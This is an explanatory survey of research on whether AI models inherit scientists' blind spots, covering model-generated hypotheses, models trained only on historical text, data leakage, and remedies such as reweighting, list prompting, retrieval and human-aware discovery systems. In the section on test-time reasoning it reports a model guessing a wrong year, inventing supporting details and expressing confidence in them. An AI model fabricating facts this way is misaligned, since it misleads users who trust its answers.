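The largest test of models' research ideas is by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to separate the puzzle each paper addressed from the paper's hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the puzzle and its background, and asked for hypotheses.

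The researchers sent each author five of the resulting hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning. The authors rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. 6,749 authors returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated the models' hypotheses lowest in social science, where researchers often disagree about how to interpret the same findings.

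Nineteen of the models answered without reasoning first, and their hypotheses for the same paper were closely alike, much like the stock answers that models give to everyday questions. The five reasoning models gave more varied hypotheses and differed from one another as well as from people. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models' hypotheses are as varied as those of human scientists.

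### The missing "no effect" hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, for example that a new drug does not lower blood pressure. People rarely proposed them in the preprints, and every model proposed them less often than people did. Even agents that could search the web rarely proposed them.

Bao and colleagues link this to the "file drawer" problem, in which scientists leave studies that found nothing unpublished. Suppose 100 teams test a useless drug and 5 find an apparent benefit by chance. If all 5 publish but only 5 of the other 95 do, half of the published studies will report a benefit. Scientists also avoid starting projects that seem likely to find nothing. Much of what they know about dead ends therefore stays in notebooks and conversations, where no model can learn it.

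Null results are a clear candidate for inherited neglect because they are useful and their absence from the record has little to do with their merit. A model trained only on the published studies of the drug would have no information about the other 90.

However, unpublished results can't easily explain the whole gap. The human hypotheses came from preprints, which are also part of the written record, though perhaps less filtered than journals. A model that copied the record would propose null hypotheses about as often as the preprints did, but these models proposed them less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models weaken rare patterns further when they compress their training text. Post-training may also contribute, for instance if raters prefer hypotheses that promise a discovery, but the study included no base models to test this. Some authors may also have written "no effect" hypotheses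 because they had already seen their results, which the models had not.

Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science for claims of no effect. The share of papers with at least one such claim had been rising, but fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They attribute the reversal to language models, although the timing alone cannot rule out other causes. If they are right, future models will be trained on papers that report even fewer null results.

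### How models' ideas differ from published ones

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 papers with ideas from nine models. The papers came from machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, the models received the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, and proposed a new idea. Another model sorted the ideas by the research gap they addressed and the method they used.

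Only 12 per cent of the human ideas were "bridges", which start from the claim that someone should connect separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence. For the models, the share was 47 to 64 per cent. Replacing one component of an existing method was the main step in 9 per cent of human ideas and 1 per cent of those from two models that Chen and colleagues examined more closely.

The two models tended to combine technical themes that were already common, so their ideas may be less likely to reveal what specialists miss by keeping literatures apart. For example, models produced 95 per cent of the ideas about "multi-omics integration", which combines several kinds of biological data, although they supplied only two thirds of all the ideas in that comparison.

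The task may have encouraged bridges, since a model given several papers and asked to find gaps across them will naturally look for links. Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and found the same preference. Still, the human authors were never given this task. They chose their own reading and could draw on failed experiments and talks with colleagues.

Switching reasoning on made the narrowing worse in this study, raising the share of bridges from 50 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning models ranged more widely in the survey, but the two studies measured different things. Bao and colleagues compared meanings, so hypotheses that name different causes count as different. Chen and colleagues compared types of idea, so two bridges count as the same even if they connect different fields. A model could therefore vary its subject matter more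 when it reasons while relying more on one type of idea. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model also isolates its effect better than comparing different models does, though Chen and colleagues tried this with only two models.

### Whether models choose the problems that people choose

In these studies, the researchers supplied the puzzle or the reading. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closer to testing which problems models choose. They had AI agents search the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how well the proposals matched papers that people published between January and August 2026, relative to how well those papers matched one another. On average, the proposals reached 26 per cent of this human level for the works they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas.

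The table shows how often each part of a 2026 paper's idea had a match, for agents given a topic. The figures are averages over the four areas, calculated from the published results.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 24.3% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 13.7% | 3.1% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

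Both models matched people on problems far more often than on approaches, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that models mainly struggle to turn a problem into a concrete approach. But human papers also match one another less often on approaches, which are more specific. Llama reached roughly 30 per cent of the human level on both problems and approaches, while DeepSeek fell from 10 per cent on problems to 7 per cent on approaches and 2 per cent on research plans. The evidence that models are especially weak at approaches is therefore mixed.

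The agents that received no topic give better evidence about problem choice. In the area of automated research, DeepSeek wrote as many proposals as there were human papers, but the proposals covered only 36 tasks, compared with 200 for the papers. Showing the agents how crowded each direction was raised the number only to 39, although systems built to avoid crowded topics may do better. When the researchers assigned topics, the proposals covered 125 tasks, and when the agents could also read one another's proposals, they covered 192. The model could work on a wide range of problems, but it rarely chose them unless it was given a topic.

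An AI proposal that matches no human research may be a good idea that people overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 documents without telling them which came from AI. For expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 54 out of 100, 15 points below the papers they matched. Proposals with no human counterpart scored 47, 26 points below human papers with no AI counterpart. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

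### Whether judges favour the familiar

That conclusion depends on reviewers recognising good ideas that their field has ignored, and the survey gives reason to doubt that they can. When one hypothesis was 0.1 closer in cosine similarity to a scientist's own than another was, the scientist tended to rate it about 0.34 points more likely to be true and 0.32 points less novel, on a scale from 1 to 9. Scientists were also more willing to adopt the closer hypothesis, even after Bao and colleagues adjusted for its quality ratings. When deciding what to adopt, scientists gave a hypothesis's likelihood of being true more than twice as much weight as its novelty.

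Reviewers with these preferences would probably mark down some sound ideas about neglected subjects. They may also have reacted to the style of the proposals, since they identified 86 per cent of them as AI-generated. But proposals with and without a human counterpart received nearly the same overall rating (39 and 38), so a preference for the familiar probably did not affect those ratings much. Researchers would have to carry out the unmatched proposals to learn how many deserved their low scores.

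Most of the other results do not rely on scientists' ratings, so a bias against unfamiliar ideas cannot affect them. The researchers counted citations, null hypotheses and bridges, and measured how closely hypotheses resembled one another. The bias matters when researchers use ratings to decide whether an unusual idea is good.

Using models as judges does not solve this. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the same hypotheses, and the correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale. Human judgment is also inconsistent, which limits how well any judge could do. In reviews from 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 per cent of the time.

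The researchers then trained an open model on the scientists' ratings. In biology and social science, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the field and the quality being rated. But a model trained this way learns scientists' preference for the familiar along with their expertise. A laboratory that used it to choose projects could overlook the same subjects that scientists neglect.

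### Narrower topics in science as a whole

AI can also narrow science without proposing any ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

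The researchers measured the range of topics in each sample of papers by the diameter of the region that the papers' embeddings covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. This difference does not mean that science has lost 4.63 per cent of its topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that scientists were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work.

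Language models can explain little of this. The most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists usually train on measurements or images, so they do not learn from written text which subjects people consider important. Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI had almost no relation to a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority, and that the availability of data mattered much more.

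Scientists use AI where there is data, and people collect the most data on subjects they already study, so the use of AI in science also follows existing human attention. A disease with few patient records would attract little of this research even if every language model rated it as important. Collecting more records might remove that obstacle, but better language models would not.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied more than a million papers and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Papers that applied existing AI tools did especially well at combining earlier knowledge in new ways, but less well at introducing new concepts. AI papers could be more original individually while covering a narrower range of topics if they make unusual combinations within a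 smaller area. However, the study counts a paper as creative only if it is both novel and highly cited, so it would miss original work that received few citations.

Neither study can establish that AI caused these differences. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been working on subjects with plenty of data and many readers.

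## Models trained only on historical text

The most direct test of whether a model can find what people missed is to train it only on text from before a chosen year, then ask it about ideas that people of the time ignored or dismissed and that later proved right. Researchers know the answers, and the training text should not contain them. No published test has yet shown such a model reaching an important idea that its period had overlooked or rejected. The existing models are small and hard to test fairly, so their failures are weak evidence about what a stronger one could do.

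This test doesn't work on ordinary models, because their training text includes what happened later. Telling them to answer as if it were 1930 doesn't solve the problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which such instructions did not reliably remove later knowledge.

### The main models

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, one of the largest of these models, on English-language books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text comes almost entirely from Harvard Library's books. Economic historians in Zurich and Cologne built Ranke-4B, a family of models with training cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 uses text from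 before 1900.

| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | about 1900 |

The token count for GPT-1900 comes from Hla's model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, and its size from Luo and colleagues.

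Levine and colleagues also trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. Talkie came close to its twin on language understanding and numeracy but did worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

### Surprise at later events

To check that a model lacks later knowledge, researchers measure how improbable it makes descriptions of later events. They add up the training penalty over a description, convert it to bits and divide by the length of the text:

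bits per byte = (total penalty in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

In English, a byte is about one letter. A description of 100 bytes with a total penalty of 90 nats scores 90 / 69.3, or 1.3.

Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the New York Times feature "On This Day". It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found a similar rise, while the curve for a modern Llama model stayed flat.

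These curves suggest that the models have learned little about later events, but they don't measure foresight. A sentence about television may score as surprising because of its vocabulary, even if the model's training text gave good reason to expect the invention.

The models also recall little about events before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues asked about 1,744 of the events and required the correct year and some further detail. The conversational version of Talkie met this standard for 34.5 per cent of events before its cutoff, TypewriterLM for at most 6.2 per cent and GPT-1900 for 5.6 per cent. Some of these failures may reflect neglect at the time, because the events came from Wikipedia timelines, which list what people now consider important. But a model that recalls so little may miss an idea simply because it hasn't learned the relevant facts.

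### Writing programs from examples

Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to write Python, which was created decades later. The prompt contained a few example functions, and each model had 100 tries at each problem. The historical models did far worse than their counterparts trained on modern text, though performance improved slowly with model size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best-known case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and a model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

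That is modest evidence that a model can use something absent from its training text. However, the prompt supplied the new idea, so the test measures how well a model learns from examples, not whether it would notice something that people of its period had missed.

### Attempts to elicit relativity and quantum ideas

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to give an AI system only what people knew before 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes a similar test for special relativity, with a cutoff of 1905. It also raises the objection that language models recombine what they have learned, whereas relativity required physicists to abandon the existing framework. That may be true, but the test is meant to find out whether models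 can do more than recombine. Many of the ingredients for relativity were already available. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, evidence that the speed of light is constant, and an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit.

Asking a model to derive general relativity is a better test of invention than of neglect. Einstein had been publishing on gravity since 1907, so a model with a 1911 cutoff might start from his unfinished work. The model could also fail because it was bad at mathematics.

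Hla tried something similar with the physics of about 1900. According to the model card, Hla trained GPT-1900 further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on experiments that contradicted the physics of the time. The prompts describe evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the model must explain why nineteenth-century theories fail. One version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

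This helped the model a great deal. Someone who knew how physics turned out had chosen the experiments that mattered, while physicists in 1899 had to work out which of many odd results were important. Before the evaluation, training had also rewarded the model for explaining such contradictions. Luo and colleagues add that the conversational GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written freely, which could have introduced later ideas. The score is therefore weak evidence that a model could find the contradictions, or the theories that resolve them, by itself.

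*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests also testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Leakage would be much less of a problem there, but the tests would be much less useful for measuring inherited neglect, because no human scientists have studied those worlds and overlooked anything.

### Electric circuits and Boole's logic

*Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)* (Sloan, 2026) proposes an easier target than relativity. In the late 1930s, Claude Shannon's master's thesis showed that electric circuits correspond to the logic George Boole had developed in the nineteenth century. Few people had thought of Boole's work as practical. Writing on both subjects was in print before Talkie's cutoff, so the model would only have to connect them.

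Sloan asked Talkie whether there might be any correspondence between logic and electricity. It replied "I think not" and added that the propositions of logic "do not admit of any illustrations drawn from electricity".

The reply fits the idea that Talkie inherited its period's blind spot, but a single answer from a small model proves little. Talkie might have given the opposite answer if asked again. When Yakura and colleagues asked it a set of moral questions 25 times each, its answers on euthanasia were split, and so were its answers on hitting children. Talkie may also have learned too little about circuits or logic, and Sloan points out that nobody has trained it to reason at length and reconsider its first answer.

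A yes would have been equally weak evidence, because the question already contained Shannon's idea. A more informative test would describe the problem of designing complicated switching circuits, ask many times for useful methods, and count how often the answers mentioned Boole. Even then, text alone might not be enough to suggest the connection. Sloan notes that Shannon worked with real circuits and knew how tangled they were.

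### Moral blind spots

Moral questions provide more systematic evidence, because some views that most people rejected around 1930 are now widely held. Yakura and colleagues turned twelve old survey questions into unfinished sentences, on subjects such as contraception, same-sex relations and married women's paid work. Talkie and GPT-5.5 completed each with a verdict and a reason, and their verdicts were opposite on ten of the twelve. Talkie's completion described interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

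*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) reports a similar problem in small Polish models, which were trained on text up to 1918 and reproduce its antisemitism. One would expect such results if next-token prediction passes on errors that most writers shared.

Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, so the figure of ten out of twelve is not a general rate of disagreement. They also had to restrict GPT-5.5 to two possible verdicts, because it took neither side in 94 of 300 initial draws. Talkie's answers do not show what people in 1930 believed, since those who could write and publish are overrepresented in the surviving text. The oldest relevant polls date from after the cutoff, and Talkie's answers matched the majority in those polls on five of the eight questions that could be compared.

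A model's less frequent answers matter more for the question of neglect, because the model may have learned a dissenting view that it rarely gives. Yakura and colleagues favoured the verdict that Talkie gave most often and don't report how often it gave the other one.

Participants who talked to Talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups unequally. A model that applied the general principle to those groups without prompting would go beyond the common view of its time. But later evidence can't settle a moral question the way it can settle a question in physics, and people still disagree about some of the twelve issues, including the death penalty.

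### Leakage of later text

If later text gets into the training data, a model can appear to predict events that it learned about from that text. Levine and colleagues found that Talkie had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced a leaked answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that their catalogue had dated by the year it began publication. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books can cause the same problem.

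Leakage could matter even if it is rare. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, the models showed knowledge of less than 1 per cent of events after their cutoffs, even by the more lenient standard. But models can sometimes learn a passage from a single appearance, so one modern preface that explains relativity could spoil the test. Kocur estimates that later text from one source makes up at most 0.38 per cent of the 3.1-billion-word Polish collection, but that could still be about 12 million words.

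Later text got into the collection for a Chinese model intended to stop at 1840. Alex Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated books by the earliest dynasty name in their opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four books still appeared to date from after 1840, and one medical classic contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

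None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed this contamination. The model's surprise at later events depended on which historical records it had trained on, so a surprise curve that rises where expected doesn't prove that the training text is free of contamination.

### Small models and modern help

Historical models are weak partly because old text is hard to digitise. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer transcription models make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts.

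The supply of old text is also limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than Talkie but still far behind today's strongest models. A larger collection might still leave out writing that libraries neglected. TypewriterLM's text is mostly American and British, so it may lack ideas published elsewhere.

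Developers also use modern models to make historical ones conversational. Talkie first learned from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Claude then judged its answers during preference training and took part in practice conversations. After this process, a smaller version of Talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words, but Claude still wrote some of the questions.

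Modern models often grade the results as well. In Luo and colleagues' recall test, a Gemini model both selected the events and scored the answers, which favoured events covered in its training data. A grading model trained on texts about relativity might also give too much credit to a vague remark about space and time.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers can reduce the problem. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie scored best of the open models at favouring authentic period answers over wrong or anachronistic ones, but it fell well behind commercial models when it had to write its own answers. A test that relies on conversation could therefore miss much of what a historical model has learned.

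### What would show that a model can see past its period

The best test cases would be ideas already in print that most experts ignored or rejected. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists did not accept this until the 1960s. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report a test of this kind.

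The test would also need rejected ideas that were wrong, because a model that rated every rejected idea as true would be right about Wegener but wrong about the sunken continent of Atlantis. Researchers could pair each rejected idea that proved right with one that proved wrong, matched by field, by how often writers mentioned it and by how firmly experts dismissed it, then check which the model rated as more likely. A model that only reflected the opinions of its time should choose correctly about half the time. With 40 pairs, it would get 26 or more right only about 4 per cent of the time.

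A family of models with different cutoffs would make the test stronger. One example is Ranke-4B, whose five cutoffs all fall between Wegener's proposal of continental drift and its general acceptance. If the models' answers came to favour drift at later cutoffs, as the evidence grew, while most geologists in the training text still rejected it, those answers would reflect the evidence better than the geologists' views did.

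Researchers would also have to report how much help they gave the model. It would be stronger evidence if the model raised Wegener's idea unasked than if it chose the idea from a pair, and agreement with a leading question would count for little. They should also check for names and terms that the model could not have worked out. If a model meant to have seen only early text used the phrase "plate tectonics", it would probably have learned it from later text. A failure would be informative only if the same model could solve equally hard problems using ideas accepted in its period.

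## Trials of ways to correct inherited neglect

Existing remedies can improve what models know about rarely mentioned subjects and widen the range of their answers, but most work only once someone has identified what is missing. A few systems instead estimate which ideas scientists are likely to think of, then search for others. These systems have found some combinations that scientists later published, but nobody has yet shown that they find important ideas that people would otherwise have missed.

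### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to train the model on more text about whatever is rare. Developers of multilingual models often set each language's share of training by the rule

share of training = *n*^*a* / (sum of *n*^*a* over all languages)

where *n* is the language's share of the available text and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1, every language keeps its natural share, and if *a* is 0, all languages get the same share. Suppose one language supplies 99 per cent of the text and another 1 per cent, and *a* is 0.3. Then 0.99^0.3 is 0.997 and 0.01^0.3 is 0.251, so the small language rises to 0.251 / 1.248, or about 20 per cent.

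Giving a small language a larger share of the training data means repeating its text. If the language supplies 10 billion of the trillion tokens available, raising its share to 200 billion in a trillion-token training run means the model sees each passage about 20 times. Some repetition helps, as Gu and colleagues found when they halved the number of biographies and showed each one twice as often. But repetition can't supply facts that nobody wrote down in that language, and a model may eventually memorise the passages without learning much more from them.

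Developers could apply the same rule to topics, but software can recognise a language far more easily than a neglected topic. Someone would have to list the topics, and if the list had only one entry for transport, West African ferries would gain only as much weight as transport in general.

Correcting some gaps requires new training text rather than edits to a model's weights. To make up for the missing "no effect" results in science, Bao and colleagues suggest training models on replication archives, laboratory notebooks that record dead ends, and experts' hunches about what won't work, but they did not test this.

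Small models lose rare material partly because it gets overwritten, and another approach protects against this. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) split a model into a core that handles every text and a large memory of extra parameters that handle only certain subjects (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*). They sorted 3.2 billion documents by meaning into 16 clusters, divided each into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had about 65,000. When the model trains on a document, it loads and updates only the memory blocks for that document's clusters, so text about football rarely disturbs what the model has stored about chemistry.

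One trial tested whether extra memory helped a model recall the atomic numbers of chemical elements. A standard model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17 per cent right for the fifth of elements that appeared least often in its training text. With extra memory equal to about a tenth of its size loaded for each question, it got 83 per cent. Each fifth contains about 24 elements, so correct answers rose from roughly 4 to 20. Gains on broader tests of specific knowledge were much smaller, from 34.1 to 40.3 per cent for a model with 160 million parameters. The full memory bank holds far more parameters than the model loads at once, so some of the benefit comes from extra storage.

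This system's clustering was automatic, so nobody had to specify which subjects were rare. But the model loads memories based on the question, so a question about the Joola could bring up the right block, while a general question about shipwrecks might not.

### Changing post-training

Developers can also train a finished model to give a wider spread of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures the spread by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two options, two picked at random will agree half the time (0.5² + 0.5²). If a model splits 90 to 10, its answers will match 82 per cent of the time. The ratio of the two figures, 1.64, measures how much more concentrated the model's answers are than people's.

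The researchers trained four small models on answers from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four models came within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. However, very small training sets could move a model further from the human level. The model that had started closest to the human spread reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

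The researchers also prove that the difference between the model's and people's matching rates can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore learn its spread, but a model can match the spread without learning the distribution. If people choose A over B 90 per cent of the time and the model chooses B over A 90 per cent of the time, the ratio of their matching rates is still exactly 1.

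This method can undo the narrowing that post-training adds, but a model that matches people's answers also keeps their neglect.

Training a model on expert judgment has a similar limit. Bao and colleagues trained a model on scientists' ratings to judge hypotheses. It picked the hypothesis a scientist preferred about 14 percentage points more often than the strongest existing models they tested, which were close to chance, but it also learned the scientists' preference for the familiar. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) extends the approach from judging ideas to proposing them, using feedback from the research community as the reward. If a field overlooks a subject, proposals about it may earn little reward, and this training could deepen the neglect.

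### Asking differently

Users can apply verbalized sampling without retraining a model. They ask for several answers with a probability for each, then draw one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, where the model might assign 0.35 to the first and 0.25 to the second. The method relies on the fact that models can often describe a spread of answers better than they can reproduce it. It also partly avoids the effect of raters' preference for familiar answers.

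Asking a model for probabilities may add little to the benefit of asking it for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. The questions were simple and had many valid answers, and the models could give up to 100. GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the valid answers with the plain request and 78 per cent with verbalized sampling. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92 and 89 per cent. A single answer covered 6 per cent.

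Asking for a long list is therefore an easy way to get a model to bring up things it knows but rarely mentions. A user who asks for a hundred shipwrecks is much more likely to see the Joola than one who asks for the most important shipwrecks. The user still has to notice which entries deserve attention, and because a list of the world's problems has no natural end, the user cannot check that it is complete.

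Longer reasoning helps less with rare facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without letting them search. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Several models gave more false answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. In one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and expressed fair confidence in the wrong year.

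Zhao and colleagues explain that reasoning only processes what is already in the model's weights, so it can't supply an arbitrary fact that the weights don't contain. It can still help the model recall a fact that they do contain, as Calderon and colleagues found when they compared results with and without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also note that reasoning can help, but that the benefit levels off as the reasoning gets longer.

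### Letting the model search

Retrieval, which gives a model documents to consult instead of relying on its memory, can nearly close the accuracy gap between regions if the model receives the right document. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* tested this with 600 true and false statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions. Three models judged each statement from memory, then with a Wikipedia lookup tool, and then with the news article that contained the answer. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the models were on statements from the Global North, which in this study includes Asia-Pacific, than on statements from the Global South.

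| Model | From memory | With Wikipedia | With the right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7 | 16.3 | 1.4 |

Access to Wikipedia left GPT-4o's gap about the same and widened the gaps of the other two models. It also made the models less accurate overall. GPT-4o answered "unclear" for 396 of the 600 statements, up from 184 without the tool, and the study counted every such answer as wrong. The models may have become more likely to answer "unclear" when they found nothing relevant, which would happen more often for places that Wikipedia covers thinly.

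The models tested date from 2024 and had a basic search tool, while current models search the whole web far more capably. The best case was also unrealistically easy, because the article often stated the verdict. Still, retrieval can't fully compensate for neglect, because it helps only if someone has written a suitable document and the model finds it.

A model's search results depend partly on what is already in its memory. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) tested which brands three AI search engines mention. More popular brands appeared more often in 23 of 24 set-ups, and the pattern was almost the same whether the engines searched the web or answered from memory. In the travel category, 45 per cent of the mentioned brands from the most popular fifth had already appeared in GPT's first search, compared with 7 per cent from the least popular fifth. GPT was evidently searching for names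 already in its memory. Popular brands may also be better, so these results do not prove that the engines neglect good brands.

Evidence on whether AI search favours popular websites is mixed:

- *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the 20 most cited sites received 20.5 per cent of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8 per cent of those from Wenxin, Baidu's assistant.
- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that the top 25 sites received between 16 and 32 per cent of citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot.
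- *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that most AI search engines cite less popular sites than ordinary search does. The median site cited by Sonar ranked 5,647th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for ordinary search. GPT's search tool was an exception, at 1,124th.

The first two results show that citations are concentrated, but not that they are more concentrated than in ordinary search. The third, which compares the two, mostly suggests that they are less concentrated. But a less popular site may still cover a popular subject, so citing it doesn't necessarily bring more attention to neglected subjects.

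Developers who want to change what AI search cites should probably start with the search step. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that most of the variation in citations arises during this step, before the model writes its answer.

### Using the map of attention in reverse

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist, found a medical hypothesis by comparing two groups of papers. The groups did not cite each other, and few people were in a position to read both. One linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to unusually viscous blood. The other reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Swanson reasoned that fish oil might therefore relieve Raynaud's disorder, and later experiments supported the idea.

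Very many pairs of subjects share a middle term, and most of these links lead nowhere. A system that searches for them automatically needs to estimate whether each link is promising and whether scientists would find it anyway.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built one that does both. They began with a network in which each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. To see which materials scientists might connect with a property such as ferroelectricity (a reversible electric polarisation), the program picks a random paper on that property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with that author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. It repeats this 250,000 times for each property, using the previous five years of papers.

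These random walks imitate how ideas spread. A scientist who reads about ferroelectricity and once worked with lead titanate may wonder whether lead titanate is ferroelectric, and a co-author may bring up another material. If many walks connect a property with a material, scientists are likely to think of the link. If two fields share few people and materials, the walks rarely pass from one to the other.

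Sourati and Evans first tested whether this map could predict what scientists would do. Using papers published before 2001, they chose the 50 most likely materials out of about 100,000 compounds for each of three energy-related properties, then checked which ones appeared in papers on that property by 2018. The predictions were on average about twice as accurate as those of a model that used only the text of abstracts. For new uses of existing drugs, they were 43 per cent more accurate. For Covid-19, up to 38 per cent of the predicted drugs entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the text-only model.

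These results are strong evidence that the map tracks scientists' attention, but not that the predictions were true. A material counted as a discovery when a paper first mentioned it together with the property, and a Covid-19 drug counted when it entered a trial, regardless of the trial's result.

They then used the map to look for ideas that scientists were unlikely to have. Each candidate received a plausibility score, based on how closely related the words for the material and the property were in published text, and a distance score, based on how many steps separated them in the network of authors. After putting both on the same scale, the system combines them in roughly this way:

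score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance

When β is 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour links that scientists are likely to see, and positive values favour links they are likely to miss. Suppose material A has a plausibility of 1.5 and a distance of −0.5, while material B has a plausibility of 1.2 and a distance of 1.5. At a β of 0, A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.2, so A ranks higher. At a β of 0.2, A scores 1.10 and B scores 1.26, so B ranks higher, because it is nearly as plausible and much further from what scientists are studying.

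As β rose, scientists later published fewer of the predictions. For the energy-related properties, Covid-19 and 70 per cent of the other diseases, they also tended to take longer to publish the ones they did. Poor predictions would produce the same pattern, so Sourati and Evans measured quality separately. For the materials they used physical calculations, and for the drugs they used how close each drug's targets were to the disease in a network of interacting proteins. These scores were available for 178 of the 404 properties and diseases.

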